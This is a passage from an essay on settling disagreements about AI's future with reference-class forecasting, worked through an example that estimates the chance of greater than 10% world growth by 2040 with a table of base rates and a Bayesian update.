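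Each side should be able to adjust its own proposal. In American disputes over wills, the judge can only uphold or reject the will, and neither side can offer the judge a compromise. Andreoni and Madoff cite a count from one county in which 40% of disputed wills went to trial, whereas fewer than 8% of other civil cases need a court to decide them. In their own experiment, people arguing over a will were also less likely to agree when the winner would take everything. A panel that had to choose between "AI is like electricity" and "AI is like a new species" would create the same problem. It would be better to let each side submit a set of weighted reference classes and revise it before the panel decides.

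Loewenstein thinks biased people are often happy to accept a neutral judge because they are sure they will win. But in the AI debate, a neutral judge may be hard to find, since most people who know enough to judge have already formed a view.

### Scoring classes on short-term predictions

If two reference classes imply different predictions for the next year or two, we can wait and see which predictions are more accurate. Suppose we trust both classes equally, and one implies an 80% probability for some event next year while the other implies 40%. If the event happens, the first class deserves twice as much weight as the second. After five such successes, the ratio is 32 to 1. But this assumes the events are independent, and the four AI surprises in the forecasting tournament were not. Five correlated successes might deserve little more weight than one.

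People have to write down in advance what their reference class predicts, because otherwise they can decide afterwards what it implied. Paying them to be accurate is not a substitute. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers. Offering them 100 euros for accurately predicting the verdict did not reduce their bias.

Scoring works best for questions about the speed of progress or adoption. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, and in the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. Some reference classes have no short-term implications. For example, the mammoths died out over thousands of years, so we can't use their extinction to predict what will happen in 2027.

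### Taking one question through the procedure

These safeguards have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose Anna doubts that AI will cause explosive economic growth and Ben expects it to. They first have to agree on a question, such as whether the World Bank's figures will show world output, after inflation, growing by more than 10% in any calendar year from 2027 to 2040.

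The 10% threshold is already a judgement, but a reasonable one, because world growth has stayed below 7% every year since the World Bank's series began in 1961, and even the slowest of Hanson's forecasts implies 19%. Anna and Ben should also require output to be more than 10% above its previous peak, because it could jump by 10% in the recovery from a terrible war or pandemic without AI playing any part.

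They can't choose their classes blind, since both know that growth has never been that fast. Drawing the threshold at random afterwards wouldn't help either, because a class of slow-growing economies gives a lower chance of reaching any threshold than a class of fast-growing ones.

Anna nominates ordinary years since 1961 and the technologies on Lipsey's list, so that she doesn't choose the technologies herself. Ben nominates past jumps in economic growth and national booms such as China's, which included several years of growth above 10%. Anna objects that China was catching up by adopting methods that richer countries already used, which the world as a whole can't do. A neutral panel agrees and removes national booms. This is another judgement, but the reason for it is about how growth happens and would apply equally if the booms had been disappointing.

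Each of them then lists the weaknesses of their own classes. Anna admits that in none of the years since 1961 could machines do most of the work that people do. Ben admits that he has only two jumps, farming and industry, and that the figures for the distant past are poor. A third person does the counting:

| Class and method | Record | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years, adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure | 0 of 65 years | 9% |
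| Ordinary years, fitting a bell curve | Average growth about 3.5%, standard deviation about 1.7 points | 0.1% |
| Jumps in growth, counted by years | 2 in 10,000 years | 0.3% |
| Jumps in growth, counted by doublings of the economy | 2 in about 27 doublings | 4% |
| Lipsey's list, without nanotechnology | 0 of 23 technologies | 2% |

The first two rows use the same class and the same data, but one result is about ninety times the other. The 9% comes almost entirely from the imaginary half-success, which has a big effect when the record is short. The 0.1% depends on the assumption that the next 14 years will be like the last 65, which Ben denies. Both figures are arithmetically correct, and no safeguard in the procedure determines which one to use.

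The two rows for jumps differ because the economy now grows much faster than it used to. Fourteen years is a tiny part of the time since farming began, but at 3% growth it is more than half a doubling. Both rows also assume that another jump would show up quickly in the growth figures, although the industrial revolution took generations to show up. Lipsey's list gives a chance for each technology but no date for the growth, so 2% is probably too high for a deadline of 2040. The list also includes the domestication of plants, which is one of Ben's two jumps.

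Anna and Ben give each of the three classes a third of the weight and split that third equally among the methods in the class. The ordinary average is then about 3%. They should publish the whole table alongside the average, because a reader who trusts only the first row will start at 9%, and one who trusts only the second will start at 0.1%.

Neither of them has to stop at 3%. Ben may raise his forecast to 30% because he thinks that AI will do nearly all mental work by 2035 and that this will remove the main limit on growth. The procedure allows this but requires him to say that the extra 27 points come from his theory of AI and not from history, so Anna can then argue with the theory.

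Finally, they agree to use growth above 5% in any year up to 2030, again leaving out recoveries, as an early test. Suppose both think such a year has a 50% chance of occurring if the world is on course for explosive growth by 2040, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing one would then raise an estimate of 3% to about 24%, and reaching the end of 2030 without one would lower it to 1.6%.

The 50% is a judgement about how gradual the change would be. If Ben expects a sudden jump late in the 2030s, he might say 10% instead, and then slow growth until 2030 would lower the estimate only to 2.8%. He has to state that number before either of them has seen the growth figures.
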